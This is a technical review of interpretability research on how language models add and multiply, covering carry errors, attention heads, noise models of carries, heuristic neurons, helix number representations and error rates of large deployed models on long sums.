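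Llama-3 writes up to three digits as one token, so it produced each of these answers in a single step and got at least 99% of the hundreds digits right in every set. Baeumel and colleagues therefore gave it six-digit numbers, which it must write as two tokens. The thousands digit, at the end of the first token, then depends on a carry from digits the model has not yet written. The larger Llama-3-70B made many other errors but showed the same weakness, getting that digit right 79% of the time with no carry, 67% with a direct carry and 48% when the carry had to pass through a 9.

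Finally, Baeumel and colleagues tested how the next column's carry reaches the digit being written. Earlier work had identified neurons in Gemma-2-9B's MLP layers that deal with the tens digit, but had found no comparable group for the units. They ran the model on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578, but replaced the output of the tens neurons with their output on a sum such as 347 + 482 = 829, where the tens produce a carry. Over 200 cases, the probability of the original hundreds digit (5 in this example) fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the next digit up rose by 48.8. This is good evidence that direct carries travel through these neurons, though some information from the units may still get through.

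### Attention heads for carries of different lengths

*How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the opposite error, in which a model adds a carry that isn't needed. When told to answer 633331 + 266667 directly, ChatGPT 4 was likely to give 900000 or another number beginning with 9. The correct answer is 899998, and no column produces a carry, since the column sums are 8, 9, 9, 9, 9 and 8.

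The researchers studied such cases by pairing sums that look almost the same. In 35556 + 24447 = 60003, a carry starts in the units and passes through three places whose digits add to 9. In 35556 + 24442 = 59998, the digits in those places also add to 9, but no carry reaches them. The researchers call the number of places a carry travels its length, so a direct carry has length 1 and the carry in the first sum has length 4.

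Mistral-7B scored 99% on sums with a direct carry and 98% on their look-alikes. At length 4, it scored 30% on the sums with a carry and 80% on the look-alikes. Those two scores add up to 110%, not much more than the 100% expected of a model that can't use the deciding column.

To find the components responsible, Wang and colleagues used activation patching. They replaced the information that each attention head reads from the deciding column with information from a matching sum that does have a carry, and measured how much the probability of the higher leading digit rose. For direct carries, patching a single head could raise it by 52 percentage points. For carries of length 2, the largest effect of any head was about 2 points.

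The most influential heads differed for each carry length, and Wang and colleagues conclude that separate heads handle carries of different lengths. The evidence for the direct-carry heads is strong, but the heads identified for longer carries have so little effect that Mistral may have hardly any that handle such carries.

The direct-carry heads behave much like the heads in the one-layer addition model that Quirke and Barez studied. As Mistral writes each answer digit, they attend to the two digits in the column to its right. When Wang and colleagues ablated the top two heads, accuracy on direct carries fell from 99.2% to 34.8%, while ablating random heads in the same layers left it at 97.0%. In Gemma-7B, ablating the top heads lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 1.5%. Nearly all the changed answers were what the column gives without its carry, so the rest of the addition still worked. On carries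 of length 10, ablating the top heads for that length made almost no difference, because Mistral already got only 18% right.

Attending to the wrong column is only part of why the heads fail on long carries. When the researchers increased the heads' attention to the column where the carry starts, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 42% at length 4, but only from 17.9% to 19.2% at length 10. Much of the information about the carry therefore seems to be missing from the heads' inputs.

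They then combined the two methods into a repair that needs no training. Before Mistral writes each digit, a program computes from the question whether a carry reaches that digit. If no carry does, the program blocks the direct-carry heads; otherwise, it increases attention to the column where the carry starts.

| Length of the numbers | Mistral-7B alone | With the intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 10 digits | 48.2% | 72.5% |
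| 20 digits | 3.0% | 38.2% |
| 30 digits | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| 60 digits | 0% | 0.2% |

This is a large improvement, but the program has already done the hard part, which is locating the carries. The experiment shows that the heads can deliver a carry when given its location, not that Mistral had represented the carry and failed to use it. The intervention also can't fix alignment errors, where the model adds digits from different columns. These account for most of Mistral's errors on long numbers.

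Training can produce a better mechanism. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B on a million sums, of which 30% contained carry chains, 30% looked similar but had no carry, and the rest were random. Two new kinds of attention head appeared. A detection head compares the digits of each column while the model processes the question. A target head then attends to the place where the carry starts. In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, for example, it attends to the 7 in the tens column and skips the three columns in between, whose digits each sum to 9.

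In the version trained on carries of up to length 10, ablating the detection head reduced accuracy on carries of length 4 from 99.7% to 55.4%, and ablating the target head reduced it to 51.6%. Neither ablation affected direct carries. The old direct-carry heads still handled the short cases, and the new heads handled the long ones. The two-layer Quirke models also kept a simple rule and added a second calculation for the cases that rule got wrong.

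Training let the model handle longer carries than before, but the new mechanism did not generalise to carries of every length. Accuracy fell sharply beyond the longest carry in the training data, and at length 12 the researchers found no head with much effect.

### A carry held as a decimal number

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose that a language model does not treat a carry as a whole number until the last moment. They define a quantity called the carry potential, Φ. For the column at position *p*, counting from the left, it is

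Φ<sub>p</sub> = Σ<sub>j</sub> *r*<sub>p+j</sub>/10<sup>j</sup>,

where *r*<sub>p+j</sub> is the column sum *j* places to the right. The true carry is Φ rounded down. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the hundreds column has Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and receives a carry of 1. You get the same figure by adding everything to the right of the hundreds column, 23 + 92 + 36 = 151, and dividing by 100.

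In their noisy quantisation model, the network has only an approximate value of Φ, which it then rounds down. The error in this value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. If δ is the fractional part of Φ, the probability of getting the carry wrong is

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds *z*. The first term covers estimates that fall below the whole number under Φ, and the second covers estimates that reach the one above.

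Suppose σ = 0.1 and Φ = 0.95. The correct carry is 0, but an overestimate of 0.05, half a standard deviation, will turn it into 1. This happens with probability Q(0.5), about 31%. With Φ = 0.5, the estimate would have to be off by five standard deviations in either direction, which happens less than once in a million.

Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. They stopped each answer at its first wrong digit so that one error could not cause others. Errors were frequent when Φ was close to a whole number and rare in between. The formula fitted the error rates fairly well with σ at about 0.05 (R² = 0.80, where 1 is a perfect fit). At the digit position they studied most closely, 93% of the errors were off by exactly 1.

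The noise level rose to 0.12 with four numbers and 0.25 with five. The same pattern appeared in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-4B, and one of the small Quirke addition models before it had finished training. "Noise" here stands for whatever makes the model succeed on one question and fail on another with the same Φ. It does not mean that the models answer at random, since Qwen3-4B always wrote its most probable digit in these experiments.

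Wen and colleagues also looked for Φ inside Qwen3-4B. In the final layer, the model's states cluster by the digit it is about to write, and within each cluster they are sorted by incoming carry. States that produce wrong answers tend to lie between clusters. The researchers then pushed individual states along the line from one cluster to the next. A state with Φ = 1.96, where the model had wrongly rounded up, needed only a small push to give the right digit, while correct states with Φ = 1.62 and Φ = 2.36 needed much larger pushes to change the digit. This fits the theory, but they report these thresholds for only four examples. Pushing a final-layer state towards another digit's cluster should also change the output however the model had worked out the carry.

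### Repairing errors with a consistency check

If a model estimates Φ well but rounds it badly, some correct digits should be recoverable from its internal state. Wen and colleagues trained one probe to read the last digit of the column sum and another to read Φ, then checked whether the digit the model predicted was consistent with both.

Suppose the column sum ends in 3, the probe reads Φ as 1.4 and the model is about to write 5. The check allows for an error of 0.1 in Φ, so the carry can only be 1 and the digit should be 4. The check therefore replaces the 5. If the probe had read Φ as 1.95, the carry could be 1 or 2, and the check would keep the 5.

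On Qwen3-4B, this check raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, and the share of completely correct sums from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected about 30% of the wrong digits and made about 2% of the correct ones wrong. Without the allowance of 0.1, it corrected 44% of the wrong digits but made 6% of the correct ones wrong, and fewer sums were completely correct than with no check.

The gains are modest. They are also weak evidence for Φ in particular, because a single probe that simply predicted the correct digit did almost as well, at 89.1%, and on Qwen3-8B it did slightly better than the check. Replacing each probe with the true value is more informative. With both probes and no allowance for error, 86.7% of digits were correct. Replacing the column-sum probe with the true column sum raised this to 90.5%, while replacing the Φ probe with the true carry raised it to 96.0%. It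 therefore seems that Qwen3-4B adds individual columns well and that the carry is the main source of its errors.

### How the three accounts relate

The three explanations are more closely related than they appear. The derivation below follows from the definition of Φ, but it is not in any of the three papers.

Take a sum of two numbers, and suppose that the *k* columns immediately to the right of the current one all sum to 9. Together they contribute 0.9 + 0.09 + …, which is 1 − 10<sup>−k</sup>. Let Φ′ be the carry potential at the last of these columns, calculated from everything further right. Then

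Φ = 1 − 10<sup>−k</sup> + 10<sup>−k</sup>Φ′ = 1 + 10<sup>−k</sup>(Φ′ − 1).

A column sum is at most 18, so Φ′ is always between 0 and 2. It follows that Φ is within 10<sup>−k</sup> of 1. A carry arrives if Φ′ is at least 1, but each extra 9 makes the difference between "carry" and "no carry" ten times smaller. If Φ′ = 1.5 and σ = 0.05, the noise model gives these error rates:

| Number of 9s | Φ | Chance of missing the carry |
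|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | Almost zero |
| 1 | 1.05 | 16% |
| 2 | 1.005 | 46% |
| 3 | 1.0005 | 49.6% |

A noisy estimate of Φ therefore behaves much like a short lookahead. It handles most single 9s correctly, but its accuracy is close to chance after two.

One-column lookahead keeps only the first term of Φ, *r*<sub>p+1</sub>/10. For two numbers, the remaining terms total less than 0.2 and can change the carry only if the lookahead column sums to 9, which puts Φ between 0.9 and 1.1. A model that looked one column ahead and guessed would therefore also make all its errors near whole numbers and produce a curve shaped like bathtubs, so the shape of the Qwen3-4B curve is not enough to establish the noise model.

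The direct-carry attention heads supply the first term of Φ. The later terms would have to come from heads for longer carries, which contribute very little in Mistral.

On runs of 9s of length 4, Mistral did much better when no carry arrived at the end of the run, while Gemma-7B scored 81% when there was a carry and only 37% when there wasn't. Random guessing and symmetrical noise don't explain this bias in uncertain cases, because both predict about the same error rate with or without a carry.

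### What would tell them apart

The accounts disagree about some sums that have nearly the same answer. The table gives the predicted chance of getting the hundreds digit wrong:

| Question | Tens sum, units sum | Φ | One-column lookahead | Noise model, σ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 + 155 = 401 | 9, 11 | 1.01 | 50% | 42% |
| 250 + 151 = 401 | 10, 1 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |
| 249 + 159 = 408 | 9, 18 | 1.08 | 50% | 5% |

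The first two questions have the same Φ, so they should be equally hard under the noise model. Under the lookahead rule, only the first of these is hard, because the second has a tens sum of 10, which always produces a carry. In both the first and last questions, a carry passes through one 9, so they are equally hard under the lookahead rule, but the last is much easier under the noise model. The noise level will vary between models, but these contrasts should remain. The attention-head account predicts the same pattern as the lookahead rule here, because difficulty depends on how far the carry travels.

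The published results don't settle this. Baeumel and colleagues' direct-carry sums include some where the tens digits add to 10 and others where they add to more, and the latter are easy under every account. Wen and colleagues group errors by Φ, but don't report whether errors also depend on the next column's sum when Φ is the same. *AI-rithmetic* finds errors at close carries in much larger models, but all three accounts would predict those errors.

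Under the strict lookahead rule, the units column has no influence when the tens digits sum to 9, whereas under the attention-head account it has some. The scores of Mistral and the Gemma models are evidence against the strict rule. A weaker version, in which models can use digits more than one column ahead but not reliably, is hard to distinguish from the attention-head account.

Another approach is to change the carry inside the model and see what happens to the answer, but this has proved difficult. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied several training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model that can write out its working. Probes could accurately read carries from its internal states. To test whether the model used this information, Dalton took pairs of sums with opposite carries into one column and tried to swap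 the carry. A successful swap would change the answer digit in that column by 1 and leave the other digits unchanged.

Pushing the model's state in the direction found by the probes did not work. A method that learns which part of the state to swap produced the expected answer for 1.6% of 64 pairs in an early version of the model and 12.5% in the final version. Ordinary activation patching never produced it on another 64 pairs. Dalton notes that the interventions may have targeted the wrong places, so the failures do not prove that the model ignores this information, but they are also a reason for caution about the Φ probe.

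### Multiplication errors that keep the right parity

Long multiplication also involves carries, so the noise model might apply there too. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested this in *Close enough?* on five small language models, using 16,991 multiplications that ranged from one digit by one digit to three digits by four.

When Qwen3.5-2B multiplied two-digit numbers, its errors did not cluster near whole values of Φ. The best-fitting noise curve had an R² of −1.74, which means it predicted error rates considerably worse than a flat line at the average would. Bolton and colleagues suggest that having to calculate several partial products and then add them obscures any simple pattern. Multiplication also produces much larger carries. When adding two numbers, a carry is never more than 1, but in 99 × 99 the carry into the hundreds column is 17.

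Accuracy still generally fell as the number of carries increased, but the errors in the tens digit had an unexpected pattern. Qwen3.5-2B got 3,542 tens digits wrong, and in 92.7% of these cases the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one (both even or both odd). Chance would give about 44%, since four of the nine possible wrong digits have the same parity as the correct digit.

Qwen3.5-2B's wrong tens digits mostly have the same parity as the correct digit. This rules out a lost or extra carry of 1 as the usual cause of these errors, because it would change the parity. In 47 × 38 = 1786, for example, a tens column that received one too little would give 7 instead of 8, whereas the model's typical wrong digits would be 2, 4 or 6. Getting the parity right is not trivial, because it depends on the carry from the units (5 in this case) as well as on the digits in the tens column. The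 model apparently tracks the tens digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself.

Errors in the leading digits of the longest products look more like addition errors. In the ten-thousands and hundred-thousands columns, 64% and 85% of wrong digits were off by exactly 1, although Bolton and colleagues had far fewer errors to count there.

The parity pattern is not a general feature of language models:

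| Model | Wrong tens digits with the right parity | Multiplications correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 92.7% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 69.5% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 67.9% | 50.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 45.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 44.0% | 28.8% |

When Llama and Gemma get a digit wrong, it has the right parity only about as often as chance. Llama normally puts several digits in one token, but separating the digits with spaces did not make its errors preserve parity. Bolton and colleagues suggest that these two models may be too inaccurate to show the pattern, since a model that is mostly guessing would not have one. However, Qwen3.5-2B got only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers right, and 91% of its wrong hundreds digits still had the right parity. Low accuracy alone therefore doesn't remove the pattern, and the difference probably lies in how the models learned to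 multiply. Bolton and colleagues studied only the models' answers, so how Qwen3.5-2B preserves parity internally is still unknown.

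## Arithmetic built from many partial rules in language models

The parity result from Bolton and colleagues shows that a model can get one property of an answer right and still get the answer wrong. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models build answers from such properties. On their account, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the numbers and raise the scores of answers that fit it. The correct answer gets the highest score because these small contributions add up. They call this a "bag of heuristics", where a heuristic is a rule of thumb that narrows down the answer without determining it.

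### Finding the neurons

Nikankin and colleagues studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on bare questions such as "226 − 68 =", with numbers up to 300 and all four basic operations. Each number and answer was a single token, so the models had to produce the whole answer in one step. To see which components affected the answer, the researchers took questions that each model answered correctly and replaced some of its activations with activations from unrelated questions, such as 21 + 17.

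In Llama3-8B, only a few attention heads mattered for arithmetic. Three of them carry information about the first number, the operator and the second number to the "=" token, with one head for each. MLP layers in the second half of the network then turn this information into an answer. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction or division, but multiplication needed 20.

The circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. The researchers measured this by ablating everything outside the circuit and dividing the correct answer's score by the highest score of any token. They then rescaled the result so that the full model gets 1 and a fully ablated model gets 0. A faithfulness of 0.96 doesn't mean that the circuit answers 96% of questions correctly, because it still gets a question wrong when the correct answer scores slightly below another token.

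An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each one adds a fixed vector to the model's running vector, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds to the input. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to keep faithfulness high. They compared the top 3,200 neurons for each operation, spread over 16 layers, with a catalogue of rules:

| Kind of rule | Example |
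|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The result is divisible by 8 |
| Digit pattern | The result has a 5 in the tens place |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are equal |
| Several results (division only) | The result is 4, 5 or 7 |

For a rule that covers 1,000 questions, for example, a neuron counted as a match if at least 60% of the 1,000 questions that activated it most fell under the rule. By this test, 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

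The 60% threshold is much stricter for some rules than for others. Only about 9% of the subtractions have a result between 150 and 180, so a neuron unrelated to this rule would overlap with it by about 9%. But half of all questions have an even first number, so an unrelated neuron would overlap with that rule by about 50%, and so the 91% figure probably includes some loose matches.

### How 226 − 68 becomes 158

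Neurons in the first layer respond to properties of single numbers. One responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another to numbers that end in 8, such as 68. Later neurons can combine such properties. One in layer 24 responds when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, which leaves 31 possible answers. The table adds three more rules of the kinds in the catalogue, chosen here as an illustration:

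| Rule about the result | Answers that fit this rule and those above it |
|---|---|
| Between 150 and 180 | 31 numbers |
| Even | 16 numbers |
| Leaves 3 when divided by 5 | 158, 168, 178 |
| Leaves 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

The neurons add to the scores of the answers they favour, rather than eliminating answers one by one like this. If each of these rules were worth one point, 158 would get four points and 168 would get three. The model can therefore still answer correctly when a rule is weak or missing, but the correct answer's lead may be small. Without the range rule, 158 would tie with 128 and 188.

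Nikankin and colleagues tested the account with two ablation experiments. When they removed all the neurons that matched one rule, accuracy on questions covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy on other questions fell less. In the second experiment, they removed neurons whose rules applied to the numbers in each question. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 of these per layer brought accuracy close to zero, while removing the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less. This is good evidence for the account, because the researchers could tell which neurons a question depended on from its numbers alone.

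They found no sign in Pythia-6.9B of an earlier method that the rules might have replaced during training, as happens in grokking. The earliest saved version that was reasonably good at arithmetic already relied on neurons of this kind, and later versions gradually gained more of the ones found in the final model.

### Why some questions fail

Llama3-8B answered 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 84% of multiplications and 92% of divisions correctly. To find out why it failed on the rest, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 questions it got right with 50 it got wrong.

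The failed questions had more matching neurons on average than the successful ones, so the failures did not seem to come from having too few rules that applied. The data better fitted a second explanation, that the matching neurons responded too weakly or did too little to raise the score of the correct answer. Their total contribution to the correct answer was slightly higher on the successful questions.

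This is only weak evidence about the cause of the errors. The difference was slight, and the analysis measured support only for the correct answer. The model gives a wrong answer when that answer scores higher than the correct one, so support for the wrong answer matters just as much. For example, a neuron that favours results between 150 and 180 raises the score of 168 as well as 158. The account also doesn't predict which class of questions should be hard, whereas the carry rule predicts difficulty with columns that sum to 9.

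### Size and last digit in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku calculates 36 + 59. They trained a separate network to reproduce the output of the model's MLP layers using components called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and followed how the features influence one another. They found two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a total near 92.
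- The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a total ending in 5, like an entry in an addition table.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method has no separate step for carrying the 1, because the size estimate already includes it. In this simplified form, the estimate only has to be within 5 of the true total. If it is off by more than that, the last digit will still be right, but the answer will usually be wrong by 10.

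The table-like features are necessary because a neuron or feature responds to the sum of its inputs. Suppose a detector for totals of 5 received separate signals from the two numbers and responded to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The questions 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers in the same positions, so their inputs would add up to the same amount as those from the first two questions. The detector would therefore respond to at least one of them too, although neither adds up to 5. To avoid this, the network needs an intermediate step between reading the two numbers and representing their total.

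When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. It kept the 9 in the tens place but changed the last digit to 8, as if adding 9 + 9. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92. So the two paths are at least partly separate, but this explanation does not always predict the last digit.

These features cover only the last digit of a sum, but the model also uses them outside ordinary arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 was active in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

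### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the internal state for a number *a* is close to

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(2π*a*/*T*), sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100],

where *C* is a matrix fitted to the model. The first term places the numbers along a line. The others place them on four circles, each of which repeats after *T* numbers. On the circle with *T* = 10, for example, 7, 17 and 27 are at the same point. A line combined with one circle gives the shape of a coiled spring, which is why they call the whole structure a generalised helix.

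To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, researchers ran it on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced its internal state for that number with the fitted helix for the right one. This raised the correct answer's score by up to 7.21, compared with up to 8.34 when they inserted the model's real state for the right number and only 3.09 when they used a polynomial with the same number of terms. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting the helix.

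Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles, much like the small modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues analysed. In GPT-J, attention heads move the two helices to the last token, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for *a* + *b*, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not identify how the middle layers combine the two helices, so this central step is still a hypothesis.

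The circles make the method less sensitive to noise. GPT-J's representations of numbers also lie close to a straight line, but a small error in position along that line is enough to reach a neighbouring number. When Kantamneni and Tegmark added numbers along the line, they got less than 20% of totals below 100 right, compared with more than 80% for the model itself.

The helix also helps to explain GPT-J's mistakes. When it gave a wrong number, the answer was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Suppose that the four circles count equally and that an answer with an error of *d* gets the score

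cos(2π*d*/2) + cos(2π*d*/5) + cos(2π*d*/10) + cos(2π*d*/100).

The correct answer scores 4. An answer that is wrong by 10 scores 3.81, because three of the circles return to the same point after 10 numbers. An answer that is wrong by 1 scores only 1.12.

Lost carries do not seem to explain the answers that are 10 too low. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that these errors were not significantly more common when the units digits added up to at least 10, which is when a carry is needed. They concluded that the model goes wrong when converting the helix into an answer, and noted that GPT-J's scores slightly favour smaller numbers, which would explain why its answers are more often too low than too high. Štefánik and colleagues, cited by Bolton and colleagues, found that the quality of these wave-like patterns predicts a model's accuracy.

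### Heuristics or an approximate algorithm

Findings of structured computation and findings of heuristics are more compatible than *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) suggests when it divides much of the research into these two camps. A neuron that reads the circle with *T* = 2 will look like a rule about even numbers, and one that reads the circle with *T* = 5 will look like a rule about remainders. Neurons that read the line or the largest circle can look like rules about ranges. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with values calculated from the helix, this preserved about 75% of the performance. The two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku are also consistent with this account, since one uses approximate size and the other uses a property that repeats every 10 numbers.

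However, none of the helix's four circles corresponds to a rule about results divisible by 8, or to a feature that Anthropic's researchers found for totals beginning with 9. The helix may also matter less in newer models. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found small sets of directions in a model's internal state that could be used to swap one answer for another. The directions most like the circles accounted for 84% of the effect in Llama 3.1-8B but only 23% in Gemma4-12B.

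The strongest reason to call the method heuristic is that no one has found a component that simply adds the numbers. Many neurons each contribute a little, and some fail to activate on problems that their own rule covers. These studies don't show that the models' rules would work on numbers of any length, as the method children learn for addition does. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models with a separate token for each digit might work differently.

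The best evidence that language models use an algorithm for arithmetic is that they reuse the same components in an organised way. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same neurons for ordinary addition and for questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model adds 8 and 6 to get 14, then converts this to February. Patching activations between the two kinds of question changes the answers predictably, which would be surprising if the model had memorised unrelated rules for each.

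Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits. When they ran Llama 3 8B on 347 + 231 but replaced the units neurons' activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773, the answer changed from 578 to 573. Across 200 pairs of sums without carries, swapping the units neurons' activations made the intended answer the most likely one 51% of the time, and swapping the hundreds neurons' activations did so 68.5% of the time.

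The separation is far from perfect. Swapping the units neurons reduced the probability of the original answer by 79 percentage points on average, but only 31 of those points went to the intended answer. About 30 went to answers that no combination of the two sums' digits would produce. The three groups together contained about 60% of the neurons in each layer, a much larger share than the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues identified.

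Gemma4-12B writes one digit at a time, but Juan and colleagues provide evidence that it represents the whole result before writing any of it. They took pairs of answers that begin with the same digit, such as 52 and 57, and replaced one number with the other in the part of the model's internal state that has almost no effect on the next digit. The first digit stayed the same, and the second changed to match the new number 77.6% of the time. If the model had only separate contributions to the next digit, the second digit would not have changed this way.

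GPT-J's errors of exactly 10 don't favour either description, because numbers that differ by 10 are close together on the helix and also fit most of the same partial rules, including those about even numbers, remainders after division by 5 and last digits.

For adding short numbers, "approximate algorithm" fits the evidence better, because the partial rules work in a consistent order and the model reuses them for other tasks. The procedure covers a limited range of numbers, and the individual neurons that carry it out are unreliable. There is weaker evidence of such organisation in multiplication and division. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix described GPT-J's internal states less well than a general statistical summary when the model multiplied by 1.5 or divided by 5. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) points out that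 one model may also use both kinds of method.

### The same neurons in different formats

A model can fail on a calculation in one format and get it right in another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as bare arithmetic, Python code and word problems. The differences were largest for multiplication:

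| Model | Bare arithmetic | Python code | Word problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |

The smallest model got more than three times as many multiplications right in code as in bare arithmetic, although the numbers were the same. This is possibly because the model uses a different circuit for each format, and some circuits are better than others.

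To test this, Naganna and colleagues ranked the most important neurons separately for each format and kept those that appeared in all three lists. For addition and subtraction, ablating all the other late MLP neurons left the correct answer's score almost intact once the shared set was large enough, while ablating only the shared neurons quickly destroyed that score. These experiments did not alter the attention heads or earlier layers, so they show only that the formats share the final part of the calculation.

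The researchers then looked for calculations that a model got right as code or as a word problem but wrong as bare arithmetic. They copied the shared neurons' activations at the last token from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80–85% of the failed multiplications. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, but copying from code gave less consistent results. Copying the same number of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost nothing.

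Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failures occur mostly because the bare format does not correctly activate the neurons in a shared circuit, rather than because the model uses a different circuit. These neurons can produce the right answer when they are activated correctly.

The experiment supports this for the last stage of the calculation, but the copied activations may have supplied the answer from the successful run rather than made the model calculate it. The researchers copied activations from layer 16 onwards. In Llama-3-8B, a probe could read the answer from the last token more than half the time by layer 19 and more than 90% of the time by layer 29. Most of the rules that matched the shared addition neurons were also about the result, not the numbers being added.

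If so, the fault starts earlier, in whatever should have given these neurons the right input. Exoo and colleagues found such a fault in their small model, where the addition circuit worked but the attention heads did not fetch the value of *b*.

Copying activations from a question with different numbers would help settle this. If the model then gave the answer to that other question, the neurons would be carrying an answer. If it instead correctly answered the question it was given, the copied activations would have triggered a working procedure. Naganna and colleagues describe a comparison with different numbers, but they base their conclusion on the comparison with random neurons.

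The overlap between formats is also clearer for neurons than for rules. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons in Llama-3-8B matched exactly the same kinds of rule in all three formats, although this was well above chance. The figure was 54% for addition and 20% for multiplication.

Between 15% and 20% of the failed multiplications stayed wrong after activations from a successful run were copied into the shared circuit's neurons. An inactive shared circuit therefore can't fully explain these failures. Other parts of the network must still have pushed the output towards a wrong answer strongly enough to outweigh the copied activations.

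## Error rates of large deployed models on long calculations

Outside researchers usually can't inspect the neurons of the largest commercial models, so most of what they know about those models' arithmetic comes from counting wrong answers. The counts show how quickly accuracy falls as calculations get longer, and the wrong digits give some clues to the cause. Companies replace their models every few months, so any error rate needs to be given with the date it was measured.

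### Sums of up to 100 digits

*AI-rithmetic* (February 2026), a paper by researchers at Google, tested six models released in 2024 and 2025. Each model was given 10,000 additions, 100 at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Both numbers in a sum had the same length, and the prompt ended "Write just the answer." All six models became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. The decline was uneven, and models were sometimes more accurate on longer numbers than on shorter ones.

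Two kinds of error were especially common:

- In a **misalignment error**, the model adds digits from different columns, as if one number had moved sideways. The correct answer to 555555 + 123456 is 679011. Moving the first number one place to the left gives 5555550 + 123456 = 5679006, so an answer that begins with 567900 counts as a misalignment error.
- In a **close carry error**, the model gets a carry wrong next to a column whose total is 9 or 10. In 10 + 19 = 29, the units total is 9, so an answer in the thirties contains a carry that should not be there. In 11 + 19 = 30, the units total is 10, and an answer in the twenties has lost a carry.

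Misalignments and close carries together made up 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Most of Claude's errors were close carries, while most of the other two models' errors were misalignments.

The researchers counted an error as a misalignment if its first six digits matched a shifted sum, and as a close carry if its first wrong digit fitted the description, whatever came after it. These percentages therefore don't mean that they could predict whole wrong answers. They estimated that about 0.002% of errors would pass the misalignment test by chance. A random wrong digit would pass the close carry test about 2% of the time, because 19% of columns total 9 or 10 and only one of the nine possible wrong digits would then fit.

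A column counts towards the 19% if its total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. The digits sum to 9 in 10% of columns, and these always count. They sum to 8 in another 9%, which count only with a carry, and to 10 in another 9%, which count only without one. The last two cases together add 9%, whatever the chance of a carry.

Another test checked the assumption that a model has the same independent chance *p* of error at every close carry. It used sums with exactly 15 close carries, which typically had about 75 digits, and counted how many of those carries a model got right before its first failure. Gemma 3 27B's results fitted the assumption closely. Several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry, near the units digit.

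### Three-digit tokens

GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, and each group becomes one token. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, but 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. Numbers of other lengths, on which GPT-5 made more mistakes, therefore end in a token with only one or two digits.

Tokens that group digits in threes from the left make the columns harder to match. In 123456, the last token contains the hundreds, tens and units, but in 1234567 it contains only the units. Singh and Strouse, cited in *AI-rithmetic*, found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced it to group digits from the right, as in 1,234,567.

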